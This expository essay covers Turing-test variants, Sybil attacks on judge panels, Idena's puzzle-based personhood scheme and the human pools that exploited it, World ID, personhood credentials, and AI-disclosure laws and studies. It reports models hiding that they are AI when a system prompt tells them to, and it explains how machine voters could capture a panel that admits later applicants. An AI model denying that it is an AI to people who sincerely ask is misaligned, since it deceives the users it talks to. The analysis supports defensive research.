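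Turing wanted the human witness to help the judge, but later organisers often gave witnesses little reason to. In the Turing Game, each human is both judge and witness for the other. A human who spots the machine immediately still loses if the other human accuses him, so he also has to show that he is human. Pretending to be a bot for fun makes no sense either, because a player who does this will probably lose as well.

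Suppose each human has a 70% chance of accusing the right player, independently of the other. They win 0.7 · 0.7, or 49%, of their games. One of them can raise this to 63% either by improving his own accuracy to 90% or by making himself so easy to recognise that his partner's accuracy rises to 90%. If each human were scored only on his own verdict, he would gain nothing from making himself easier to recognise.

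### Who won

The humans won 76.12% of the games that ended with a win or a loss. Each human chooses between two players, so two humans guessing at random would both be right only 25% of the time.

However, a human surrendered in 25.42% of all games. Humans won 47.69%, machines won 14.96%, and the remaining 12% or so ended in some other way. If surrenders count as losses, the humans' share of wins drops from 76% to 54%. Some players who surrendered may have been unable to decide, and others may have got bored.

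The humans lost almost one decided game in four, and in each of those games at least one of them accused the other human, which meant accepting the machine as a partner. Individual humans' verdicts were therefore between 76% and 88% accurate. The lower figure assumes that both humans were mistaken in every lost game, and the higher that only one was.

In a shared chat, unlike in Jones and Bergen's separate windows, the machine can back one human's suspicion of the other and read how the humans write. Lewandowski and colleagues print a sample prompt that tells the chatbot to play James, a 23-year-old economics student from Manhattan, to copy the length and style of the earlier messages, and to decide, as a person would, whether a message needs a reply. The chatbot wouldn't need the last instruction in a two-person chat, where every message is addressed to it.

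The three chatbots in the experiment evidently didn't make full use of this. Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that the models of the time couldn't keep up a group discussion at a human level. They call their results preliminary, and the conclusion is now two years old.

Humans did better in longer games. Their accuracy reached about 80% after two or three minutes, or 15 to 20 messages, and then levelled off. More than half of the games lasted longer than three minutes, and some lasted 25 minutes. The players chose when to vote, so this doesn't prove that the extra time caused the improvement. People who vote after 30 seconds may also be less careful.

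The human players' skill also seems to affect how often a chatbot wins. Lewandowski and colleagues score each player as (wins + 11) / (losses + 11) over roughly the last 100 games. They rate each chatbot using only games in which both humans score above 1, and give more weight to games with higher-scoring players. One chatbot, AllTalker, won 24.74% of its games by a plain count but 11.70% by this weighted count. The size of the drop is uncertain because there were few games and few strong players.

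### TuringHotel

In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026) made the machines judges too. They brought together 17 people and 19 language-model agents on a platform called UNaIVERSE. A program placed the participants in rooms of four, where they appeared as A, B, C and D and talked about anything they liked for three minutes. Each participant then had to say which of the other three were human. Nobody knew how many humans were in the room, and there could be none. Participants then moved on to new rooms.

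The human judges had an accuracy of 72.1% and the machine judges 46.9%. The human judges recognised 65.8% of the humans they met, but half of the participants they marked as human were really machines. (One caption suggests that these two figures refer to recognising AI, but the explanation that Di Maio and colleagues give only makes sense if they refer to recognising humans.)

If all three figures come from pooling the verdicts on individual participants, the results for every 100 participants that the human judges assessed must have been about as follows.

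| Participant | Marked human | Marked machine |
|---|---|---|
| 28 humans | 18 | 10 |
| 72 machines | 18 | 54 |

The human judges were therefore right about 66% of the humans and 75% of the machines. They made more mistakes about machines in total because they met more of them. Someone who marked everybody as a machine would also have been right 72% of the time, so overall accuracy alone doesn't show skill. The judges did have some skill, since they marked humans as human much more often than they marked machines as human.

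Di Maio and colleagues also write that an answer counted as correct only if it named all the humans in the room and nobody else. There are eight possible answers about three participants, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. If the 72.1% refers to complete answers, the table doesn't apply and the human judges did better than it suggests. Even then, 12.5% is too low a baseline, because in a room with no other humans, a person who marks nobody gets a perfect score without reading the conversation.

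Like the live judges in other experiments, the machine judges called too many participants human. Di Maio and colleagues don't give separate accuracy figures for human and machine targets in the text, but they describe the mach judges as recognising a moderate share of what they were looking for while often mistaking other machines for people. The judges' accuracy varied little with the model they were judging.

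Human and machine judges' scores aren't strictly comparable, because people and machines in the same room assess different participants. In a room with two people and two machines, each person assesses one human and two machines, while each machine assesses two humans and one machine. A person who always answered "human" would score 33%, while a machine that did the same would score 67%.

### What gave the machines away

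Humans wrote 5.3 words per message on average. The machines' messages were more than three times as long, and each machine sent about 3.5 times as many. Humans also made about twice as many spelling mistakes. People identified Qwen2.5-14B least often, at 64.1%, and it also came closest to the human rate of mistakes. They identified gpt-oss-20b, the largest model, most often, at 74.1%. With only four models, these patterns may be coincidental.

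The machines' talkativeness gave them away, but it also made the humans harder to recognise. In most rooms, machines sent between 60% and 95% of the messages, so a human judge looking for another human had only a few short lines to go on. Machines can drown people out in this way without coordinating.

These were weak opponents. All four models are small and freely available, and the sample prompts start by telling the model that it is an AI assistant. One model was told to be lazy, and another to play a formal 62-year-old librarian who gives references. None of the sample prompts included advice on passing for human, although the agents were told on arrival that they were in a Turing test.

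The human sample was small and unusual too. Thirteen of the 17 people worked or studied in computing, and their average accuracy was 72.8%. The two from the humanities and social sciences averaged 50%, but two people are too few to generalize from. The same people judged repeatedly, so extra rounds add less information than extra people would. Some mistakes may have been errors in filling in the form.

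### From verdicts to a vote

A majority vote in a TuringHotel room could fail in the same way as a panel of one human and two AI judges from Lancaster's pilot. Suppose the people judge perfectly, the machines call everybody human, and nobody votes on themselves. In a room with two people and two machines, each machine gets two votes for "machine" and one for "human", so the majority is right. With one person and three machines, each machine gets one vote for "machine" and two for "human", so all three pass.

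In the jury test Turing described in *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), a machine had to fool a "considerable proportion" of the jurors, who weren't asked for a joint verdict.

The usual argument for a joint verdict is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If every judge is right more than half the time and the judges' mistakes are independent, a majority of a larger odd-numbered panel is right more often, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows. Take judges who are each right 65% of the time in deciding which of two witnesses is human. A majority of three is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

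0.65³ + 3 · 0.65² · 0.35 = 0.275 + 0.444 ≈ 71.8%.

With nine judges, at least five must be right. The chance that exactly *k* of them are right is C(9, *k*) · 0.65^*k* · 0.35^(9−*k*), where C(9, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* judges from nine. Adding this up for *k* = 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 gives

0.219 + 0.272 + 0.216 + 0.100 + 0.021 = 82.8%.

Nine identical copies of a judge that is right 65% of the time always vote the same way, so their majority is also right 65% of the time.

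Now suppose that one operator controls three of the nine votes and has a machine in the test. He knows which witness is his, so he needs no skill at judging to vote wrongly every time. At least five of the six honest judges must then be right:

6 · 0.65⁵ · 0.35 + 0.65⁶ = 0.244 + 0.075 = 31.9%.

| How the nine votes are cast | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| Nine independent judges | 82.8% |
| Six independent judges, plus three copies of another | 74.7% |
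| Nine copies of one judge | 65.0% |
| Six independent judges, plus three votes that are always wrong | 31.9% |

Three copies lower the panel's accuracy by only eight percentage points, because they are still right together most of the time, while three hostile votes lower it by 51 points. One hostile vote out of nine lowers the majority's accuracy to 70.6%, and two lower it to 53.2%, at which point a single honest judge would be more accurate than the panel.

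Enlarging the panel doesn't help if the operator's share of the votes stays the same. Honest judges who are right with probability *p* can expect to win a large vote only if the hostile share is below 1 − 1/(2*p*), which is 23% when *p* = 65%. At that accuracy, if the operator keeps a third of the votes, the majority becomes increasingly certain to be wrong as the panel grows. Honest judges who were right 90% of the time could withstand a hostile share of up to 44%.

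### Nine judges that are worth two

Real panels of language models fall between independent judges and copies of one judge, since the models share habits even when nobody controls them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this loss of independence with nine models from seven families. Their main task was to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, not to judge who was human. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people.

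The panel was right 72.0% of the time. Kohli calculated that nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. The best single model scored 71.8%, so adding the other eight barely improved accuracy. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391. By the formula that Hossain and colleagues also used, the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones, and even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only about 2.6 (1/0.391).

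Agreement among these judges was also weaker evidence than it would be from independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time. Kohli tried giving more weight to the more accurate models, as well as another standard way of combining votes. Across four sets of items, these methods recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy, even with the right answers used to set the weights.

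### One operator, many voters

An operator who wants three votes out of nine has to appear as three different participants. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack, the name Douceur gave it in *The Sybil Attack* (2002). He was studying networks in which computers store or check one another's data. Such a network keeps several copies of a file in case one computer fails, but the extra copies don't help if they are all secretly on the same machine.

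Douceur assumes that participants know one another only through the messages they send. Without a trusted authority, two strangers can prove they are two people only by doing something that one of them couldn't do alone. For example, every participant might have to solve a hard puzzle within a short time or store a large amount of data. An attacker can still pass as several participants, in proportion to his resources. If he has 50 times the computing power of the weakest participant the network accepts, he can pass as 50 participants.

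The puzzles also have to go to everyone at the same time. Otherwise, the attacker solves one under one name, frees his computer and solves the next under another name, and there is no limit to how many names he can collect. (Storage is a partial exception, because the network can keep asking to see pieces of the stored data.)

Participants could instead vouch for newcomers. If a newcomer needs *q* vouchers, *q* cooperating attackers can vouch for as many false participants as they like. A single attacker with enough resources to create *q* false identities can do the same. The honest participants must also check newcomers at the same time, or an attacker can show a different identity to each group of them.

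Douceur concludes that a network without a trusted authority is safe only if all participants have nearly equal resources, all identities are checked simultaneously, and each identity needs more vouchers than there are attackers. He considers these conditions unrealistic for a large network. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, which covers 90 papers, also finds no general solution.

A conversation test is a poor way to stop one person from posing as many. A person can hold only a few conversations at a time, but an operator with language models can run thousands. Even if the judge never mistook a machine for a human, one person could pass the test 20 times under 20 names, because it doesn't show that each name belongs to a different human.

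### When the test chooses its own voters

The attack does more damage if those who pass the test can vote on who passes next, because a machine that gets in then helps judge later applicants. With an ordinary judge, an error lets in one machine but doesn't change who judges the next applicant.

Suppose nine honest judges, each right 65% of the time, decide by majority whether an applicant is human. An operator keeps sending in machines, and each one that passes replaces an honest judge and votes to pass the operator's next machine.

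| Seats the operator holds | Chance that his next machine passes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 17.2% |
| 1 | 29.4% |
| 2 | 46.8% |
| 3 | 68.1% |
| 4 | 88.4% |
| 5 | 100% |

If the honest judges' errors are independent from one application to the next, the operator needs about six attempts on average to win the first seat and about 14 in total to win five. He then has a permanent majority, so he can admit every machine he sends and turn away every human.

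More accurate judges slow this down a great deal. If each honest judge is right 90% of the time, the operator needs about 1,370 attempts on average to win five seats. But a program can easily apply many times, so the panel would also have to limit applications per operator, which requires knowing which applications come from the same operator.

Douceur similarly argues that when members vouch for newcomers, false identities among the first members undermine every later endorsement. The problem can't be detected from the vote count, because a seven-to-two vote for a newcomer is good evidence that the newcomer is human only if most of the seven are independent humans, and the evidence for that is the earlier votes that admitted them.

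Unlike the Turing Game, an open website has no record of who was human to check verdicts against. To prevent machines that pass the test from voting to admit other machines, it has to choose voters by some means other than that test. The operator's machines may still fool the panel 17.2% of the time, but each success won't make the next one more likely.

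## Idena and personhood credentials: replacing the judge

A website whose members vote on newcomers needs a way to count people that doesn't depend on those votes. Several projects have tried to build one, and most don't use conversation. Members of Idena, a blockchain network (many computers that keep matching copies of a public ledger), still have to take a test. They all take it at the same time, so nobody can take it repeatedly under different names.

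### A test that the candidates set and mark

Idena launched in August 2019 and promised each person one vote and one share of the rewards. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) describes how it worked until May 2022. Nikulin is a founder of Idena, and he and Berman own some of its currency.

The test consists of picture puzzles called flips. A flip shows the same four pictures in two orders, only one of which tells a story, such as flour, dough, a frying pan and pancakes.

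1. A newcomer gets an invitation to join.
2. Before the session, members make new flips, each from a random pair of words. According to Idena, a member who hasn't submitted three flips can't take part.
3. The flips stay encrypted until the session starts. Even then, Idena shows two of the four pictures, and their order, only to the people who have to solve that flip.
4. At a fixed time, every one to three weeks, all the candidates solve six flips each within two minutes.
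5. In a longer phase afterwards, the network compares the candidates' answers. An order that at least 66% of them chose becomes the right answer, and a flip with less agreement doesn't count.
6. Candidates who got enough flips right receive newly issued currency and keep their status until the next session.

In Idena, the candidates are the witnesses and together act as the judge. The scarce resource is two minutes of human attention at a set time. In the forum thread *Can anyone come up with attacks for Idena?*, a defender put the time per flip at 12 to 15 seconds, or 72 to 90 seconds for six. Some people, especially children, can go twice as fast, so one person might keep up two identities, but the defender thought nobody could keep up three. Based on anecdotal evidence, Ohlhaver and colleagues put the limit at two or, very rarely, three.

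Marking by majority has the same weakness as reCAPTCHA's voting. Suppose one program answers for 31% of the candidates and gets a particular flip wrong. People solve about 95% of flips correctly, so the right order gets 0.69 · 95%, or just under 66% of the votes. The flip then doesn't count, and the program's mistake costs it nothing. At that size the program could hardly fail, because the only flips left would be ones it had solved. To turn its wrong answer into the official one, it would need about 64% of the candidates. (Each flip really goes to a random group of candidates, so the shares would vary from flip to flip.)

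### How machines do on flips

Programs can solve many flips, although an article in CoinDesk defends such puzzles on the ground that they come from human common sense, while programs can eventually solve whatever a program generates. *FLIP Reasoning Challenge* (Plesner, Kuzhagaliyev and Wattenhofer, 2025) tested models from 2024 on flips from Idena's early sessions. The best single model solved 77.9% and a combination of 15 models solved 85.2%, while people had solved 95.3%.

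Idena has two pass marks. A member needs 75% to be "verified", which gives them a vote, and 92% over at least 24 flips to be "human". If every flip is equally hard and the answers are independent, the chances of reaching each mark at the earliest opportunity are as follows.

| Solver | Verified (9 of 12 flips) | Human (23 of 24 flips) |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 7% | under 0.001% |
| Best single model | 74% | 2% |
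| 15 models combined | 91% | 11% |
| Average person | over 99% | 69% |

So the models of 2024 would usually have qualified for a vote, but seldom for the higher status. Nearly a third of people also miss the score required for that status on their first attempt.

These figures may not apply to Idena's later flips. In August 2022, after the sessions that supplied the test flips, the network began adding noise to the pictures to confuse image-recognition programs. On the other hand, the tested models were poor at interpreting images. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 69.6% of flips from the images themselves and 75.2% from another program's captions. Newer CAPTCHA results suggest that its successors are much better at interpreting images, but there seems to be no published test of a 2025 or 2026 model on flips.

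Up to May 2022, according to Ohlhaver and colleagues, no bots got in. Idena's trouble came from people.

### Paid to be human for two minutes

As the network grew, some accounts began sending their rewards to the same address at the same time, which suggested that a program controlled them all. In December 2020, a Russian operator told the Idena team that he had found over 500 people willing to take part for pay in local currency. Modified versions of the software hid each account's private key, the secret code that controls the account, from the person solving the flips. A video from an Egyptian operator showed children taking part.

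Idena's rules made it hard to buy accounts outright. The network locked 20% of all rewards as a stake, and anyone with the private key could withdraw it, which cancelled the identity. A buyer therefore couldn't trust a seller who might have kept a copy of the key. Operators avoided this problem by keeping the keys themselves and hiring people for each session.

Running a pool paid well. Between January 2020 and May 2022, an account earned a median of $14 per session and never less than $1.60. Ohlhaver and colleagues estimate that a session took about 15 minutes of work and that median wages were $2.18 an hour in Russia and $0.72 in Indonesia. At those wages, an operator would have paid about 55 cents per session in Russia or 18 cents in Indonesia, and kept over $13 of a typical reward. Nobody outside the pools knows what operators actually paid.

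In March 2021, Idena let accounts join pools openly, mainly to expose hidden pools. A pool collected its members' rewards but had only one vote. By May 2022, the network looked like this (smaller pools make up the rest).

| Type of account | Accounts | Rewards | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| On its own | 27% | 18% | 89% |
| In a pool of more than 15 | 61% | 70% | 2.4% |

Eleven months earlier, 62% of accounts had been outside any pool. Ohlhaver and colleagues examined the 31 pools that had ever exceeded 100 accounts and found signs in all of them that outsiders held members' keys. Payments between the pools linked them to 23 operators, who controlled at least 40% of the network's accounts and 48% of its rewards. Three operators controlled 19% of the accounts and 24% of the rewards.

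The evidence that operators controlled these accounts is strong, since separate people rarely make the same transaction in the same instant. There is less evidence that the members didn't understand the arrangement. Some may have knowingly left their keys with someone they trusted, and the evidence against this is mostly the absence of advertisements, complaints and lawsuits. But two operators, who ran about 14% of all accounts, confirmed that they paid people to take part. The 40% could also be too low, because the study left out 84 medium-sized pools with another 21.5% of the accounts.

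Throughout, real people looked at the pictures in the flips and answered honestly, so the network correctly counted them as human. Somebody else then used the result, as happens with paid CAPTCHA solvers.

Idena protected its elections by giving each pool one vote, so hundreds of accounts under one operator counted as a single voter. But the rule relied on pools declaring themselves. An operator could have dissolved his pool, waited three sessions and voted with every account. Ohlhaver and colleagues saw nobody do this, apparently because pooling was more profitable.

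Idena then changed its rules to consider how much currency each member had locked up, and two of the three biggest operations closed after later rule changes. Idena was still announcing sessions in October 2024, and Plesner and colleagues had counted 153 periods between sessions by early 2025. It is unclear whether the network still operates in late 2026.

### Counting bodies

In 2008, the computer scientist Bryan Ford had proposed a simpler way of counting people. At what he called a pseudonym party, everyone who wants a token enters a closed-off space before a set time. The organisers shut the entrances, then let people out one by one, giving each a token at the exit. Nobody gives a name or shows a document. Many parties take place at once, in one city or across neighbouring time zones, so nobody can attend two.

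The judge is whoever stands at the exit, and the job is easy because no machine can yet pass for a person who is physically present. The test relies on the fact that a person can be in only one place at a time. A dishonest organiser could still hand out tokens for people who never came, so each party needs outside observers.

Attendance is harder for people who are ill, in prison, at work or far from a town. The reply is that people already turn up in large numbers for concerts, protests and religious services, usually without pay. That shows many people can attend, but those who can't would lose their vote or account.

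An operator could hire people to attend and hand over their tokens. He would have to pay them for a journey and perhaps an hour of their time, instead of a quarter of an hour at home. Ford's group in Switzerland has a partial remedy from its work on online voting, where a voter registers in a private booth and leaves with a real credential and some identical-looking fakes. The system accepts votes cast with a fake but doesn't count them, so a buyer can't tell whether the credential he bought is real. This works for secret ballots, but on a website the buyer would soon see whether his account could post.

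### Scanning eyes

World ID counts people with a camera, using their eyes as the scarce resource. It comes from a project, originally called Worldcoin, that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded. A device called the Orb photographs a person's irises, turns the pattern into a code, and compares it with the codes of everyone already enrolled. If none matches, the person gets a World ID. A program is again the judge, but it has to decide only whether a living person is in front of the Orb and whether that person's eyes are already enrolled.

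Looking for duplicates gets harder as more people enrol. If the codes of two different people match by accident once in a billion comparisons, the Orb wrongly rejects 0.3% of newcomers when 3 million people are enrolled, and 1 − 1/*e*, or 63%, when a billion are. A scheme for the whole world therefore needs a far lower error rate per comparison than one for a single city.

World ID had enrolled over 3 million people by the end of 2023, and it opened in the United States in May 2025. Elsewhere, authorities have objected to the way it recruits. In January 2025, Brazil's data protection authority barred it from paying people for scans, because payment could distort their consent. In May 2025, Kenya's High Court ordered it to delete the biometric data it had collected there.

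After enrolment, people prove their status with a secret on their phone, and they can sell access to it. Ohlhaver and colleagues cite 2023 reports that sellers on Chinese websites offered World IDs from Cambodia and Kenya, allegedly for $30. The project has proposed checking the holder's face on the phone, and letting people return to an Orb for a new identity that cancels the old one. The second measure, which was still only a plan in December 2023, would let sellers cheat their buyers, as Idena's stake did. The project admits that it can't fully trust a user's phone and that determined attackers may fool an Orb.

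### A credential without a name

In *Personhood credentials* (2024), Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues describe a more general scheme, in which the issuer could be a government, a company or another organisation. The scheme relies on AI systems being unable to pass for a person offline or break well-made cryptography. The issuer gives each person at most one credential, which the holder can use on a website without revealing who they are.

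In a typical design, the holder's phone keeps a secret number *k*. For each website *s*, the phone computes a pseudonym F(*k*, *s*), where F is a function that nobody can run backwards. It also proves that *k* belongs to someone on the issuer's list, without revealing which entry. The pseudonym stays the same whenever the holder returns to a website, so the website can limit the holder to one account. Each website gets a different pseudonym, and websites can't link a holder's pseudonyms even with the issuer's help.

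Polkadot, another blockchain network, documents a registry of this sort, in which each product sees its own alias for a person and can't link it to the person's account. This solves the cryptographic problem, but the issuer still has to decide who gets onto the list, which makes it the judge. Credentials are scarce because the issuer gives each person only one.

### When the holder lends it out

All these schemes establish that a person was once in the right place or solved the right puzzle, but not who is typing now.

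| Scheme | Judge | Scarce resource | What a machine gets from a willing person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idena | The other candidates | Attention at a fixed time | An account until the next session |
| Pseudonym party | The people at the exit | Presence in one place | A token until the next party |
| World ID | The Orb and its iris codes | Eyes | An identity until the holder cancels it |
| Personhood credential | The issuer | One credential per person | A credential until it expires |

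Adler and colleagues accept that some people will lend or sell their credentials, and aim to limit how many one operator can get. The prices suggest this could work against mass abuse of a large website. A million World IDs at $30 each would cost $30 million, compared with $1,000 for a million paid CAPTCHA solutions, and each ID would have to come from a different person. Credentials protect a small jury much less, because five IDs, enough for a majority on a panel of nine, would cost $150.

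Lending a credential to an AI agent is sometimes harmless. A person might let an agent book a table with his credential, and Adler and colleagues count this as a use for personhood credentials, because the restaurant can tell that a real person is behind the request. The same arrangement would defeat the judge in Turing's game, since a human could present his credential and let a language model write every answer.

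Privacy also makes lending harder to detect. Researchers found Idena's pools because payments on the network are public. If an operator rented 500 private credentials and used each on a different website, neither the websites nor the issuer could connect them. Short expiry dates and repeated checks would raise the operator's costs, but honest holders would have to go through the same checks.

### Privacy, exclusion and the issuer's power

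Unlinkable pseudonyms answer the objection that the issuer could track people across the web, but they don't protect the information people hand over when they enrol. World ID says it stores only the iris code unless the person agrees to let it keep the images. People can't change their eyes if their code leaks, though a thief would also need their private key to empty their wallet.

Credentials also exclude people who lack the required documents or device, or who are unwilling to be scanned. Proponents reply that enrolment is voluntary and that several issuers could offer different ways to enrol. Enrolment becomes less voluntary as more websites require a credential. Ohlhaver and colleagues call this a "free but forced" choice, because someone who distrusts a dominant network may have to join it anyway to get a vote or an income.

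An issuer can refuse people, cancel their credentials or invent people who don't exist. Adler and colleagues want several issuers so that no single one has this power, but this makes the count of people less reliable. A website that accepts five issuers may admit the same person five times, and a corrupt issuer among them can create as many false people as it likes. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues, 2020) reviews schemes that try to do without trusted issuers by having people assess one another. Douceur's result applies to these schemes, so they are open to Sybil attacks unless unrealistic conditions hold.

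Ohlhaver and colleagues propose abandoning a single count of humans and giving more weight to proposals that win support from groups that usually disagree, so that 500 hired voters wouldn't count as 500 separate opinions. This requires a network to learn a lot about who is connected to whom, though the researchers themselves warn against solving the problem by surveillance.

### Making the machine own up

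The other fix keeps the judge but changes what the machine is supposed to do. Under a duty to disclose, an operator can be worse off if its machine passes for human, which is the machine's aim in Turing's game.

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that talk to people so that users know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. *RealityTest* gives 2 August 2026 as the date Article 50 starts to apply. A company that breaches it can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Since 2019, a narrower California law has banned using bots to mislead people in order to sell something or influence a vote.

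If deception earns the operator *g*, and he pays a fine *F* with probability *p*, lying is worthwhile only when *g* is more than *p* · *F*. For a large company selling a customer-service bot, *p* may be high, because a regulator who already knows the product is a machine can ask it whether it is one and check its answer. An anonymous fraudster has little to fear, because someone would have to notice that his witness is a machine and then find him.

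How often models disclose that they are AI depends mostly on their instructions. *Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) tested six text models with 20 versions of the question "Are you an AI?" under 35 different system prompts (the operator's standing instructions). As plain assistants, most of the models disclosed it almost every time. When the prompt only gave them a character, such as a 20-year-old called Jane, most did so less than 50% of the time. When it told them never to say they were AI, the rate was below 1.5% for all six. Adding an instruction to always disclose raised the rate, but it stayed below 25%.

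*RealityTest*, from some of the same researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, covers newer models and uses questions that real people wrote. When given a role to play but no instruction about disclosure, 17 text models disclosed that they were AI between 8% and 92% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest rate, and GPT-5.1 disclosed 86% of the time, compared with 13% for the older GPT-4o. The wording of the question accounted for more of the variation than the choice of model did. Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed nearly 90% of the time with no role, and under 5% after a one-sentence instruction not to.

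Suppose a judge asks directly whether a witness is a machine, people never say yes, and the machine admits it with probability *δ*. The judge is right with probability ½ + ½ · *δ*, whether he questions one witness and assumes it is human unless it admits otherwise, or questions two and guesses when neither admits it. His accuracy is 95% when *δ* is 90%, which is better than GPTZero did on transcripts, and 52.5% when *δ* is 5%.

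Gausen and colleagues want developers to train disclosure into the model itself, so that an operator's prompt can't switch it off. They answer the objection that this would spoil role-play by saying that the model need only break character when someone sincerely asks whether it is human. It could still answer yes to "Are you my girlfriend?", which they treat as a question about a role. They reject a universal password that would make any model disclose that it is an AI, partly because attackers would know which phrase to train the model to ignore. However, a fraudster can download a model with open weights and retrain it not to disclose at all.

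The approach also depends on people asking, and only 31% of the replies that *RealityTest* collected put the question directly.
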